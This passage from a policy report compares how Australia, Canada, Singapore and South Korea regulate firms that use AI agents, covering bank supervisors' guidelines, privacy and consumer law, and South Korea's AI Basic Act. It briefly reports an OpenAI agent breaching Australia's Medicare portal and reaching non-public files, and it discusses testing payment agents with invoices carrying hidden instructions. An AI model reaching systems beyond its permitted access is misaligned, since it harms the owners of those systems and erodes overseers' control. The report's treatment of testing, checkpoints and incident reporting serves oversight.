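Canada also tried to pass a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but it failed in January 2025. That left firms that use agents under the general law of contract, negligence, privacy and consumer protection. Much of this law is provincial, so a company can face different rules for the same agent in different provinces. Courts in the common-law provinces would analyse the drill and the paint in broadly the same way as an Australian court, but Quebec has its own civil code.

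### Objections to relying on existing law

Much of existing law applies only after someone has been harmed. Clayton Utz made this point in 2024, and it was a main reason for the guardrails. In its *Media Release* (2025), Digital Rights Watch accused the government of lacking the desire to regulate large companies' AI systems before they harm people. Relying on law that applies only after harm is a particular problem when the victim may never find out. The customer with the drill knows that the shop refused her refund, but a job applicant filtered out by an agent may not know that an agent was involved.

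Some existing laws do work in advance. Australia's medicines regulator, for example, oversees AI in medical device software. But this protection depends on the field, and the Lowy Institute's *Australia bets old laws manage new AI risks* calls reliance on older laws "a structural gamble" because some risks involve privacy, competition, employment and national security at once. Bello y Villarino and Fraser counted at least 21 mandatory or quasi-mandatory state and federal policies on the use of AI in government alone. The AI Safety Institute is supposed to help regulators coordinate, though Fraser thinks its budget is too small for everything the government expects of it.

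Ordinary law also takes time to become clear, because judges develop it case by case. Bello y Villarino and Fraser found almost no Australian test cases on AI in negligence, consumer, discrimination or administrative law. Small claims like the one over the drill rarely reach a court that sets precedents. Until more cases reach those courts, a firm has to guess how much supervision of its agent counts as reasonable care.

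There is still a respectable case for waiting, because a government that legislates early may regulate the wrong thing. Bello y Villarino and Fraser cite the technology scholar David Collingridge, who observed that rules are easiest to change before anyone can foresee the need, and hard to change once the need is obvious. Waiting only works if the government acts quickly once it finds a gap, and Australia's record of doing so is poor. In 2024 it committed to consulting on a second round of privacy reform, and in July 2026 it was still listing that consultation as a priority.

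The approach also depends on regulators hearing about failures, because they can't report gaps they don't know about. An OpenAI agent breached the Medicare portal in June 2026, but nobody disclosed it until September, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Rules on data breaches may not have helped, because they protect personal information. The agent reached non-public files but obtained no personal details, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. In November the government announced that it would create a regulator to oversee AI companies and require them to report hacks, according to Stanciuc's *Australia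 plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026).

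## What bank, privacy, consumer and health regulators require of firms that use agents

A government can control how banks use agents without passing an AI law, because a bank needs a licence to operate and must keep satisfying the regulator that granted it. Makers of medical devices are in a similar position. The hardware shop, by contrast, will probably deal with a regulator only after a customer complains.

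### Powers that financial regulators already hold

To keep its licence, a bank must let supervisors inspect its records and question its staff. It must also follow rules on model risk, which cover calculations it relies on, such as a formula that scores loan applicants, and rules on outsourcing, which keep it responsible for work it hands to a supplier. A bank that buys its model from an American company is therefore responsible for its agent much as if it had trained the model itself.

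Supervisors can punish a bank without first going to court. In November 2023, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, barred DBS from non-essential IT changes and new acquisitions for six months. DBS, Singapore's largest bank, had suffered repeated outages. MAS could impose similar restrictions on a bank whose agent kept failing.

Much of what supervisors publish is guidance, but a bank has more reason to follow it than a shop has to follow IMDA's framework. A Singapore bank that ignores an MAS guideline commits no offence, but MAS can consider this when it assesses the bank's risk. Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), also works largely through guidelines, and the Superintendent can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice.

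### The rules in Singapore, Canada and Australia

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026, after a consultation that began in November 2025. The guidelines apply to every financial institution and every form of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*), including AI agents (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). The main expectations are that firms should make clear who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks from development to retirement, control the risks of other companies' AI, and do all this in proportion to the danger (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*).

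The guidelines' sections on oversight and risk management apply from 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and staff capability apply from 7 October 2028. The life-cycle controls include testing and monitoring, which matter most for agents. Until then, MAS's older rules on technology and outsourcing still apply. MAS also plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents it would find useful. Meanwhile, firms can use a risk-management toolkit that covers agents and was written with help from 24 banks, insurers and other companies, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026).

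OSFI published the new version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, effective 1 May 2027. The current version covers only deposit-taking institutions, according to Mondaq's *OSFI quarterly release updates for capital adequacy model risk management*. The new one covers all federally regulated institutions, including insurers, and all their models, whether built or bought, according to Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025). OSFI stresses in its *Backgrounder* that the guideline bans no modelling technique.

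E-23 covers all models, so it applies to the model inside an agent, but it is less suited to the rest of the agent. An accurate model can still do damage if the bank gives it a login with too many permissions, and OSFI addresses login controls mainly in its separate guideline on technology and cyber risk.

Australia has two main financial regulators. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises the safety of banks, insurers and pension funds. Its binding standard on operational risk, CPS 230, took effect in July 2025 and covers suppliers and business continuity, whatever technology a firm uses. ASIC, the corporate regulator, licenses firms that sell financial services, and the law requires those firms to act "efficiently, honestly and fairly". A firm that lets an agent give careless financial advice could break that duty.

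| Regulator | Main rule for agents | Who is covered | Start | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAS | AI risk-management guidelines | All financial institutions in Singapore | October 2027 and October 2028 | Guidance, which MAS uses in assessing firms |
| OSFI | Guideline E-23 on model risk | Federally regulated institutions in Canada | May 2027 | Guidance, backed by powers to give orders |
| APRA | CPS 230 on operational risk | Banks, insurers and pension funds in Australia | July 2025 | Binding standard |
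| ASIC | General duties of licence holders | Firms licensed to sell financial services in Australia | In force | Statute, with civil penalties |

The Australian rules are the most binding of these, but they were not written for AI, whereas Singapore's non-binding guidelines deal with it directly.

### A bank agent that moves customers' money

Suppose the hardware shop's bank offers it an agent that monitors its balance, moves spare cash into savings and pays suppliers when bills fall due. The agent runs on an American company's model. Regulators in all three countries would expect broadly the same things of the bank. The most detailed account of these expectations comes from the debate over MAS's draft guidelines of November 2025, and the final guidelines may differ in places.

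The bank first has to record that the agent exists. MAS's draft called for an up-to-date inventory of all AI use. E-23 also requires an inventory, with a risk rating for each model, according to Blakes' *OSFI releases final Guideline E-23 for model risk management*. The payment agent's entry would sensibly name its owner, the model and version, what the agent may do, and its known weaknesses. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for banks, asset managers and other financial firms in Asia, asked MAS whether several agents on one underlying system need separate entries, because it feared the list would become unmanageable. But an agent that makes payments carries very different risks from one that reads balances, even if they share a model, and a single entry would hide that difference, which is what a supervisor most needs to know.

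The draft also asked firms to rate each use of AI by its possible impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. ASIFMA objected to treating all agents as complex, because a simple model that affects clients can be riskier than a complicated internal tool. That is a fair point about an agent that summarises research for staff, but the payment agent would still get a high rating on impact alone.

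Next, the bank has to test a model that it cannot inspect. Under MAS's draft, a bank would run "compensatory testing" when a vendor discloses too little about its product. ASIFMA asked how little disclosure would trigger this testing. The threshold matters because few developers of agents publish their internal safety results. The bank could test an agent by creating dummy accounts and sending it duplicate bills, invoices with altered account numbers, and invoices with hidden instructions.

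Such tests need to be large. To be 95% confident that the agent makes a wrong payment less than once in 1,000 times, the bank would need about 3,000 independent trials without an error. If the agent made 100,000 payments a day across all the bank's customers, an error rate just under that limit would mean almost 100 wrong payments a day. The result would also hold only for the kinds of invoice in the test, and fraudsters would look for other kinds.

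The bank therefore needs to check each payment as the agent tries to make it. MAS and a group of financial firms proposed a way to do this in a July 2026 white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). A checkpoint verifies and records each action an agent proposes before the agent can carry it out, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). For the shop, the checkpoint could be ordinary software that confirms the supplier is on an approved list, the amount is within a limit, and nobody has already paid the bill. If the agent tried to send $9,000 to an unknown account, the payment would wait for a person.

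Firms have tested SAFR in payments, wealth management and other areas, but it remains an industry proposal. Such a checkpoint also cannot catch a payment that follows every rule but is still wrong, such as one for paint that never arrived.

The bank has to keep more detailed logs for an agent than for older software. ASIFMA warned MAS that it is often unrealistic to expect a bank to reproduce an AI system's results. If so, the bank cannot count on rerunning the agent to find out why it paid the wrong supplier. It needs to have kept the invoice, the shop's instructions, the model version, each tool call and the decision made at the checkpoint.

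The draft also mentioned "kill switches". ASIFMA replied that these may not be feasible for some systems, and asked when a bank could use a milder control, such as slowing the agent down or disabling only part of it. For payments, the bank can simply revoke the agent's access to the payment system and leave the model running, which does not depend on the vendor. Staff or ordinary software must then handle the bills already in the queue.

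A backup is also necessary in case the vendor withdraws the model, as Anthropic had to do with two of its models in June 2026. APRA requires banks to set limits on how long payments and other critical operations can be disrupted, and to be able to stay within those limits. A bank would struggle to meet that standard if its payments depended on one foreign model and it had no substitute ready.

### What the bank needs from the vendor

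The bank needs the vendor's test results, details of how the vendor handles customers' data, and warning before the model changes. ASIFMA told MAS that vendors often change AI products without notice. It wanted any notice requirement to focus on providers of general-purpose AI that a bank contracts with directly, such as OpenAI, and not on every supplier that adds an AI feature. This would save banks a lot of work, but they could then get no notice when an update to office software adds an agent.

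Banks asked OSFI how to approve changes to a model that learns continuously. In its *Guideline E-23* letter, OSFI tells institutions to set their own criteria for what counts as a material change. A bank could do the same for a hosted model by running a fixed set of test payments every day and doing a full review if the results shift, which would catch some changes the vendor never announced. For models that banks cannot see inside, OSFI refers them to the principles in B-10, its guideline on third-party risk.

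Australia's rules on suppliers are the most specific. If a bank relies on a supplier for a critical operation, APRA requires a formal agreement that gives APRA access to the supplier's documents and lets it visit the supplier's sites. APRA can gain these rights over a foreign company it does not supervise, but only through the bank's contract, which the supplier can refuse to sign. Barry Sookman's *OSFI E-23 Guideline and Its Impact on Financial Institutions* notes that contracts between Canadian institutions and their suppliers were already complicated before E-23 added another layer.

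ASIFMA, a financial industry association, argued that vendors should remain accountable for whatever they control, and that banks should not have to manage AI that runs entirely inside a supplier's systems. MAS did not go that far. Under its final guidelines, a financial institution is accountable for the AI used in its services even when another company develops or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

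This rule is better for customers because the hardware shop has a contract with its bank and no practical way to pursue an American developer. It also gives the bank a strong reason to demand information or choose a different vendor. But it does not enable the bank to fix a fault in the model. If every vendor refuses the same request, the bank can only limit what the agent does or go without it.

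A bank has to report a serious agent failure quickly. MAS requires notice within an hour of discovering a serious malfunction, OSFI within 24 hours, and APRA within 72 hours for incidents with a material effect on the bank. These deadlines are much tighter than anything that applied to OpenAI after its agent breached the Medicare portal. But they start only when the bank notices the failure, and one wrong payment to a paint supplier would not normally count as serious.

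### When the customer brings the agent

The shop might instead use its own agent and give it the shop's banking password. In November 2026, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised consumers not to do this. *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026) reports that Chia said a bank cannot tell whether such an agent has the customer's full authority or is staying within its instructions. He also asked who is responsible if the agent gets a transaction wrong, but did not claim to have an answer.

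Australian customers who let an agent make payments could have less protection than they expect. Most banks there follow the ePayments Code, which generally protects customers from unauthorised transactions. But customers who voluntarily disclose a password can be liable for the resulting losses, and a bank could also argue that a payment by the customer's own agent was authorised.

MAS's planned solution is a "know your agent" protocol, named after the "know your customer" checks banks already carry out. A customer's agent would have to show the bank whom it represents, what authority it has, what it may do, and where it comes from. The bank could then decide what to allow and give the agent a separate, secure channel, so the customer would not need to share a password. MAS will also set up a sandbox (a supervised trial) in which agents manage companies' cash and make payments with digital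 money. Each company will set its agent's mandate, and the bank will set its own controls and conditions for accepting instructions.

This approach relies more on limits than on human approval of each step. According to *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (Tan, 2026), Menon, who used to run MAS, defended limits by comparing an agent to a portfolio manager hired by a wealthy family. The family does not approve every trade, and Menon saw no reason to give an agent looser boundaries than an experienced manager. The analogy works for limits but less well for consequences, because a portfolio manager can lose a licence and a career, and the bank has no equivalent way to deter an agent.

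### Privacy regulators

Privacy regulators cover far more industries than bank supervisors, but most cannot routinely inspect a firm's software. Their rules focus on what a firm tells people and what it does with their data.

Australia's new transparency duty on automated decisions, which starts on 10 December 2026, covers decisions that a program makes alone and those where a program does something "substantially and directly related" to the decision. A bank therefore cannot avoid the duty by having an employee click "approve" on whatever its agent recommends. Refusing a customer a loan would affect her rights or interests enough for the duty to apply, but moving $200 into her savings account probably would not.

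Few customers read the privacy policies where these disclosures will appear. The duty also doesn't cover many small firms, quite possibly including the hardware shop, because most businesses with an annual turnover of $3 million or less are exempt from the Privacy Act.

South Korea and Quebec give people stronger rights than Australia does over fully automated decisions. Since March 2024, people in South Korea have been able to request an explanation of such a decision if it affects them significantly, and in some cases to refuse it. In Quebec, a firm must tell people when it makes a decision about them entirely by automated means, explain the main reasons on request, and let them put their case to an employee who can review it. Both rules are narrower than Australia's, however, because they cover only fully automated decisions. A firm may be able to avoid them by adding a human reviewer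 who rarely disagrees with the agent.

The regulators' powers also differ. Quebec's regulator can impose large fines. Canada's federal privacy commissioner can investigate and make recommendations under the main private-sector privacy law, but cannot fine a company for ignoring them. South Korea's regulator has been willing to confront foreign developers, and in 2025 it had new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek suspended.

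When an agent runs on a foreign model, the rules on sending data abroad may matter as much as the rules on decisions. An Australian firm that discloses personal information to a company overseas is generally accountable for what that company does with it. Canadian law similarly keeps a firm responsible for data it gives another company to process. The payment agent may send the model a supplier's name, a bank balance and the text of an invoice each time it considers a bill. The bank can reduce its exposure by removing any data the model does not need.

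### Purchases by agents

Most shops need no licence from the consumer regulator, so it cannot inspect their agents in advance as a bank supervisor can. It usually relies on complaints and then goes to court.

That can work even when the software is complicated. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued the hotel-comparison site Trivago in 2018 because its rankings favoured hotel booking sites that paid it more, while its advertising suggested that it helped people find the cheapest deal. Experts examined the ranking algorithm for the court, which ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million in 2022. That was almost four years after the case began, and a seller could replace its agent many times in that period.

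Agents that buy on a consumer's behalf pose a harder problem, which the Australian government has been examining since July 2026 as part of its work on agentic commerce. Suppose a customer tells her agent to buy a cordless drill, and it buys one with a cord. If the drill is faulty or does not match its description, she has the same rights as if she had chosen it herself. But if the shop described it accurately, she has no general right to return it just because her agent chose badly.

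She might have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, since consumer law also requires companies to provide services with due care and skill. But she would have to show that a lack of care caused the agent's mistake, and the company would probably reply that her instruction was unclear. The government could give consumers a short period to cancel purchases that an agent made, or require agents to confirm purchases above a certain price. A right to cancel would protect consumers better, since they may approve a purchase without reading the confirmation, but sellers would bear the cost of other companies' bad agents.

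### Health regulators

Health regulators decide whether software needs approval based mainly on its intended purpose. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, monitor or treat a patient. An agent that books appointments falls outside the rules, as does a tool that only writes up what a doctor and patient said. But that tool may become a medical device if an update makes it suggest a diagnosis.

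A foreign manufacturer needs a sponsor in Australia to sell a medical device to hospitals there, even over the internet. The sponsor applies to have the device listed and must report serious injuries and deaths connected with it, so the TGA has someone local to question and, if necessary, penalise. Banking rules don't give MAS or APRA a similar local representative for the developer of a bank's model.

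The intended-purpose test also creates a gap. A developer can sell a general-purpose model without making medical claims, and a doctor can then use it to choose a dose. The TGA may have no device to regulate, although the doctor is still professionally responsible for the decision. If a software company builds a dosing agent on that model, the company probably counts as the manufacturer and has to show that the agent is safe without knowing how the developer trained the model.

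The Australian government began reviewing health law for AI in 2024, and the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) reviewed its own rules at the same time. The TGA concluded in 2025 that its framework was largely suitable but that some definitions needed work, including who counts as the manufacturer. When an agent combines one company's model with another's tools, that definition determines who has to do the testing.

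### Strengths and gaps

Sector regulators know what failure looks like in their fields. A bank supervisor knows that a payment to a new account on a Friday afternoon is a common sign of fraud, which a general AI regulator would have to learn. Supervisors can also see risks that no single firm can. If ten banks use the same foreign model, each may test its agent properly and still be unprepared for all ten agents to fail on the same day. In July 2026, MAS and Singapore's banking association set up a taskforce on the cyber and technology risks that frontier models pose to the sector, according to Tan's report on the guidelines.

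A single agent can work across several sectors, however. A patient's agent could book a scan, send her records to the clinic, pay the bill and claim the money back from her insurer. If it sends the wrong records and the insurer rejects the claim, the privacy, health and financial regulators may each see only a small part of the failure, and none is clearly responsible for the agent as a whole.

Many trades have no specialist regulator. The hardware shop must obey consumer law, and perhaps privacy law, but nobody will check whether its refund agent has a spending cap. This is reasonable while the likely loss is small, but harder to defend for a recruitment firm, whose agent could reject thousands of applicants before anyone notices a pattern.

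Even supervised firms vary in how well they manage AI. When ASIC reviewed 23 licensed financial firms in 2024, nearly half had no policies that considered fairness or bias towards consumers. Regulators also vary in their AI expertise. MAS has spent years working on AI with the banks it supervises, while a small privacy office may have few people who can read an agent's logs.

Because the technology changes quickly, MAS states general expectations, lets each firm decide how to meet them, and adds detail as it learns more. ASIFMA supported this approach because detailed rules could quickly become obsolete, but it also asked for checklists, templates and more direction on systems with several agents. Those requests are hard to reconcile with its warning against prescriptive rules, and they suggest that even large banks are unsure what good control of an agent involves.

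## A general AI law with duties for developers and deployers: South Korea

A general AI law can cover firms that no specialist regulator supervises, such as the hardware shop or a recruitment agency. South Korea's AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, came into force on 22 January 2026. It applies to almost every industry, and an enforcement decree sets the thresholds and procedures. The European Union passed a general AI law earlier but is phasing it in, so South Korea's was the first to take full effect, according to *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026).

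Much of the Act promotes AI. According to ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), it was the first statute in any country to combine a national AI strategy, support for industry and regulation. The regulatory part was the hardest to agree on. An earlier bill lapsed in 2024 after civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected. The National Assembly then merged 19 new bills and passed the result in December 2024, and the chair of its legislation committee suggested amending any unfinished parts later. The Act took the term "high-impact AI" from Canada's failed AI and Data Act.

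### Who has duties under the Act

The Act regulates two kinds of "AI business operators". A developer develops AI and provides it to others. An AI-using business operator uses a developer's AI to offer an AI product or service. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, gives OpenAI and the Korean company Naver as examples of developers, and Wrtn, which offers a writing service, as an example of an AI-using operator. Anyone who only receives an AI product or service is a "user" and has no duties.

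The Act also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. An American company that sells an agent online to users in Korea therefore has the same duties as a company in Seoul. AI used only for national defence or security is exempt.

The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, interprets "AI-using business operator" narrowly in its guidelines. A company counts as one only if it provides AI to someone else, so a company that uses AI for its own work is a user. Many lawyers had expected the term to mean the same as "deployer," but the ministry worried that this would burden every industry.

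Park illustrates the consequence with a hiring tool that one company develops, a second resells, and a third uses to choose between job applicants. Under the EU's law, the hiring company would have duties to protect the applicants. Under the Korean guidelines, the developer and the reseller have duties to protect the hiring company, and the applicants do not count as users. Park, a law professor who sits on South Korea's presidential AI council, objects that a hiring company can protect itself by contract. The objection is strong because an applicant has no contract with anyone in the chain. The guidelines do recommend that operators consider people like the applicants, but Park finds little basis for this in the statute. He also thinks "AI-using business operator" naturally means a deployer, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

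Unless a court rules otherwise, a deployer has duties under the Act only if it offers the AI to others, for example by putting an agent on its website.

### The three regulated classes

The first class is generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. Most agents run on large language models, so nearly all of them fall into this class.

High-impact AI is AI that operates in one of ten listed fields and could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. The fields in CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), include energy, health care, transport, public services, school assessment, and judgements about people such as hiring and loan decisions. The government can add fields by decree. Whether a system in one of these fields poses a serious enough risk to qualify depends on the likely harm to basic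 rights and how often it could occur.

According to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*, the ministry excludes systems where a person takes part in the final decision, because it considers them controllable. This makes the class very small, and Park reports that the ministry could point to few current examples besides cars that drive themselves without a human ready to take over. The exclusion also assumes that the person really makes the decision, which is probably not true of someone who approves two hundred of an agent's recommendations in a morning.

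A system counts as high-performance AI if its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, it uses state-of-the-art technology, and its risks could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. California uses the same training threshold, while the EU's is ten times lower. When Park wrote in early 2026, no Korean model reached 10²⁶, and outside estimates put only a few American models above it, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. In practice, the duties for high-performance AI therefore apply to foreign frontier developers.

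Park points out that the threshold counts only the computing used in training, although models increasingly gain ability from the computing they use while running. An agent built on a model just below the threshold could work on a task for hours, or in many copies at once, and do more than a larger model that answers immediately.

### Notices and labels

An operator that offers generative or high-impact AI must tell users in advance that the product runs on AI. It can do this in the terms of service, on the screen or on a sign at its premises. For an agent that customers chat with, an opening message or a permanent logo is enough. The duty does not apply if the use of AI is obvious, or if a company uses the AI only for internal work.

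Operators must also label what generative AI produces. Within a service, a logo on the screen is enough. If a user can download or share the result, the label must be part of the file. It can be visible, audible or hidden in machine-readable data. If it is hidden, the operator must also tell the user about it once. Deepfakes, meaning sound, images or video that people could mistake for the real thing, must carry a label that people can recognise.

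These labeling rules suit images and video better than agents. A label can warn viewers that a video is fake, but an agent that pays a bill or deletes a customer's record produces no content to label.

### Duties for high-impact AI

The duties for high-impact AI, listed in Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), are more relevant to what agents do. An operator must have a plan for managing risks and a plan for explaining the system's results, including the main criteria behind them and an overview of the training data, as far as technically possible. It must also protect users, assign people to supervise the system, and keep records of all these measures for five years. It must publish the main points of its plans and the supervisors' names and contact details, but can leave out trade secrets.

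The ministry's guidelines add practical steps, such as detecting errors, building in an emergency stop, inspecting the system regularly and training staff. The guidelines assign these steps to developers and resellers, although many take place after deployment. Park argues that a developer often has no contact with the people affected and no way to intervene. The deployer sets an agent's permissions, spending limits and checkpoints, but under the ministry's reading it usually has no duties. Developers of open models face a further problem, because they are supposed to inform and train companies that may have downloaded the model anonymously.

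Some firms, such as makers of digital medical products and self-driving cars, are exempt from some or all of these duties if they comply with the laws for their own field.

Operators must also "endeavour" to assess how high-impact AI affects people's basic rights before offering it. Park notes that this is the only duty meant to protect everyone affected, including the job applicant. It is also the weakest, since the ministry cannot penalise a company for skipping the assessment. Companies' main incentive to do the assessment is that public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed.

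### Safety duties for the largest models

A company with a high-performance system must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks from development to retirement. It must also have a process for monitoring and responding to safety accidents, and must submit the results to the ministry. This reporting duty is the only one in the Act that gives the government regular information about a foreign frontier model.

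However, the article that creates these duties sets no deadline for reporting an accident. If an OpenAI agent broke into a Korean government portal, as one did in Australia, the article alone would not require the company to tell the ministry within any set period.

### The domestic representative

A foreign AI company without an address or office in South Korea may have to appoint a domestic representative, a person or firm there that deals with the ministry on its behalf. It must do so if it met any one of these thresholds in the previous year:

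- total revenue of at least KRW 1 trillion (about $660 million)
- revenue from AI services of at least KRW 10 billion (about $6.6 million)
- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year

The dollar figures come from the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. A company must also appoint a representative if the Ministry of Science and ICT has fined it for disobeying an order. The ministry's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) was stricter, and a request for documents after an incident would have been enough to trigger this duty. The final rule is weaker because a smaller company can cause a serious incident without disobeying an order.

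The representative submits the safety results for the largest models, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and helps the company comply with the duties for such systems. A company with a Korean office, such as OpenAI, may not need a representative, since the ministry can contact that office.

### Fines, orders and the grace period

The maximum fine is KRW 30 million, or about $20,000. The ministry can directly fine a company that fails to notify users or appoint a representative. It can fine a company that lacks labels or a risk management plan only if the company disobeys an order to correct this. According to Cooley, an American law firm, the ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. Losing the Korean market for a month would cost a frontier developer far more than the fine.

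The ministry has put both fines and investigations on hold for at least a year, according to its final statement of 21 January 2026, as reported in MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). Published accounts differ because the ministry changed its plan. Cooley describes a one-year grace period for fines, while Shin & Kim and the International Trade Administration describe one that also covers investigations. The ministry's November 2025 release promised to defer only fines, although Asia Business Daily reported that the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had told the National Assembly two weeks earlier that he was also considering a delay for investigations.

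The grace period has exceptions for serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. The duties also remain in force, so a company that hides its use of AI has been breaking the law since January 2026. But deferring investigations weakens the Act more than deferring fines does, because the ministry will seldom learn that a company has no risk management plan unless it investigates, while any customer can see that a notice is missing. The grace period cannot end before 22 January 2027.

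### Office, shopping and lending agents

The Act affects agents very differently depending on who uses them and for what. The table shows how it applies to agents that run on a generative model, under the ministry's current interpretation.

| Agent | Deployer's duties | Supplier's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Office agent that reorders a shop's stock | None, because the shop is a user | Notice and labels |
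| Refund agent on the shop's website | Notice and labels | Depend on whether it supplies a model or a finished product |
| Shopping agent that a consumer uses | None, because the consumer is a user | Notice and labels |
| Lending agent that a bank buys for internal use | None, because the bank is a user | Notice, labels and, if the agent is high-impact, the further duties |
| Lending agent that a bank builds for internal use | Disputed | No separate supplier |

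In every case, the developer of the underlying model also has safety duties if the model is high-performance.

If the office agent orders four hundred tins of paint by mistake, the shop has not broken any duty under the Act, even if it never set a spending limit for the agent. The supplier that received the order is not a user of the agent, so the Act does not protect it.

The refund agent is different because the shop offers it to customers. *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, by the lawyer 이 (2026), gives almost the same example, an online shop that builds a customer service chatbot on another company's model. The shop must tell customers that they are dealing with AI. But retail is not one of the ten fields, so the shop doesn't have to cap refunds, keep logs or have a person approve large payments. The company behind a consumer's shopping agent has no such duties either. On these points, a shop that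 follows Singapore's voluntary framework would do much more than one that only complies with the Korean Act.

The lending agent may be the least clear case, even though lending is a listed field. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, raised the problem at a seminar on 16 November 2026 (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). A bank that screens applications with AI it built itself could argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI. It might then be neither a developer nor an AI-using operator, and might not even have to tell applicants about the AI. Kang did not claim that such banks are exempt, but wanted the law changed to rule out this argument.

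The result could also depend on the design of the bank's website. If applicants chat with the agent and it decides their loans, the bank is probably offering them an AI service, which would make them users. If they instead fill in a form that the same agent reads, they may not be users, even though a wrong refusal would harm them just as much.

A loan officer's involvement complicates this further. The ministry told reporters that it excludes cases where a person takes part in the final decision, but according to Park, its guidelines cover some loan reviews that AI significantly affects. If an officer consults an AI-generated score, as in Kang's example, someone has to work out how much the score influenced the officer, and the criteria are unclear. The applicant may still have a right to an explanation under South Korea's privacy law, but only if the decision was fully automated.

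### Unclear scope and missing redress

Other boundaries are just as uncertain. Kang asked whether the Act's reference to loan assessments also covers insurance premiums or automated investing, and whether its reference to hiring covers other personnel decisions. She wanted companies to be able to tell in advance which uses are high-impact, not for all of these uses to be classified that way. Some firms are considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers but may fall outside the Act.

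At the same seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly's research service focused on agents, which can take many steps in a short time, making it hard to find the one that went wrong. Jeong wanted the law to separate the roles of the model's developer and the company that runs the agent, and to require records detailed enough to reconstruct an accident. Jeong also wanted it to settle who is responsible if a model worked properly when the developer supplied it but a later update introduced a fault.

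Jeong also complained that the Act does too little to help victims get compensation. The ministry's guidelines ask operators to try to compensate users after an incident, but users include the bank and the hiring company, which can usually look after themselves. A rejected applicant has to rely on ordinary civil law, as the customer with the drill does in Australia. Jeong suggested connecting the Act to existing liability rules and insurance, but also wanted the government to assess the costs of any new rule before adopting it.

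### Minimum regulation and its critics

The ministry calls its approach "minimum regulation". Kim Kyung-man, its director general for AI policy, said the ministry was trying to set minimal norms because it had not taken this path before. The government wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and it has domestic companies to protect. Naver, for instance, has about 63% of the Korean search market, compared with Google's 30%. The ministry also wanted to avoid duplicating the work of regulators in medicine, finance and nuclear power.

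Another advantage of a lenient general law is that the government can tighten it quickly. It can add a high-impact field or lower the threshold for the largest models by decree, and can end the grace period any time after January 2027. Australia would have to pass a new statute to make similar changes. But the Korean government can also use this flexibility to loosen the Act, and so far it has mostly done so.

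When the ministry published the draft decree, *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (Lee, 2025) summed up the opposing complaints as "Effectively unregulated" and "Detrimental to competitiveness". Civic groups made the first complaint, and the day after the Act took effect, four of them accused it of ignoring citizens' safety and human rights. They have a good case on agents, because the Act bans no use of AI outright, its high-impact class is almost empty, and most deployers have no duties.

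Start-ups, which made the second complaint, particularly feared investigations. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported the concern that a single investigation could cripple a young company. In April 2025, the legislator Hwang Jeonga proposed a bill to delay the regulatory provisions for three years, but it failed to win support in committee. *통합적 접근의 명암* (김 and 오마르, 2025), the Korean edition of ITIF's report, argues that the computing threshold, the labels and the high-impact rules create paperwork without making companies more accountable.

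Both complaints can be right, because a small company's main cost under the Act is working out which duties apply, not the fine. A $20,000 fine would hardly affect OpenAI, but a ten-person start-up that resells a hiring tool could spend that much on lawyers just to learn whether the tool is high-impact. Businesses were still unsure in September, and by then the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about transparency, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. Clearer rules would help start-ups without weakening anyone's protection. The ministry is revising its guidelines on high-impact AI and aims to finish in January 2027, or by the middle of that year at the latest, according to 서울신문's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026).

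### The 2026 bills and the November framework

Legislators have tried to fill some of the gaps. Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, they introduced nine bills to amend the Act, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026).

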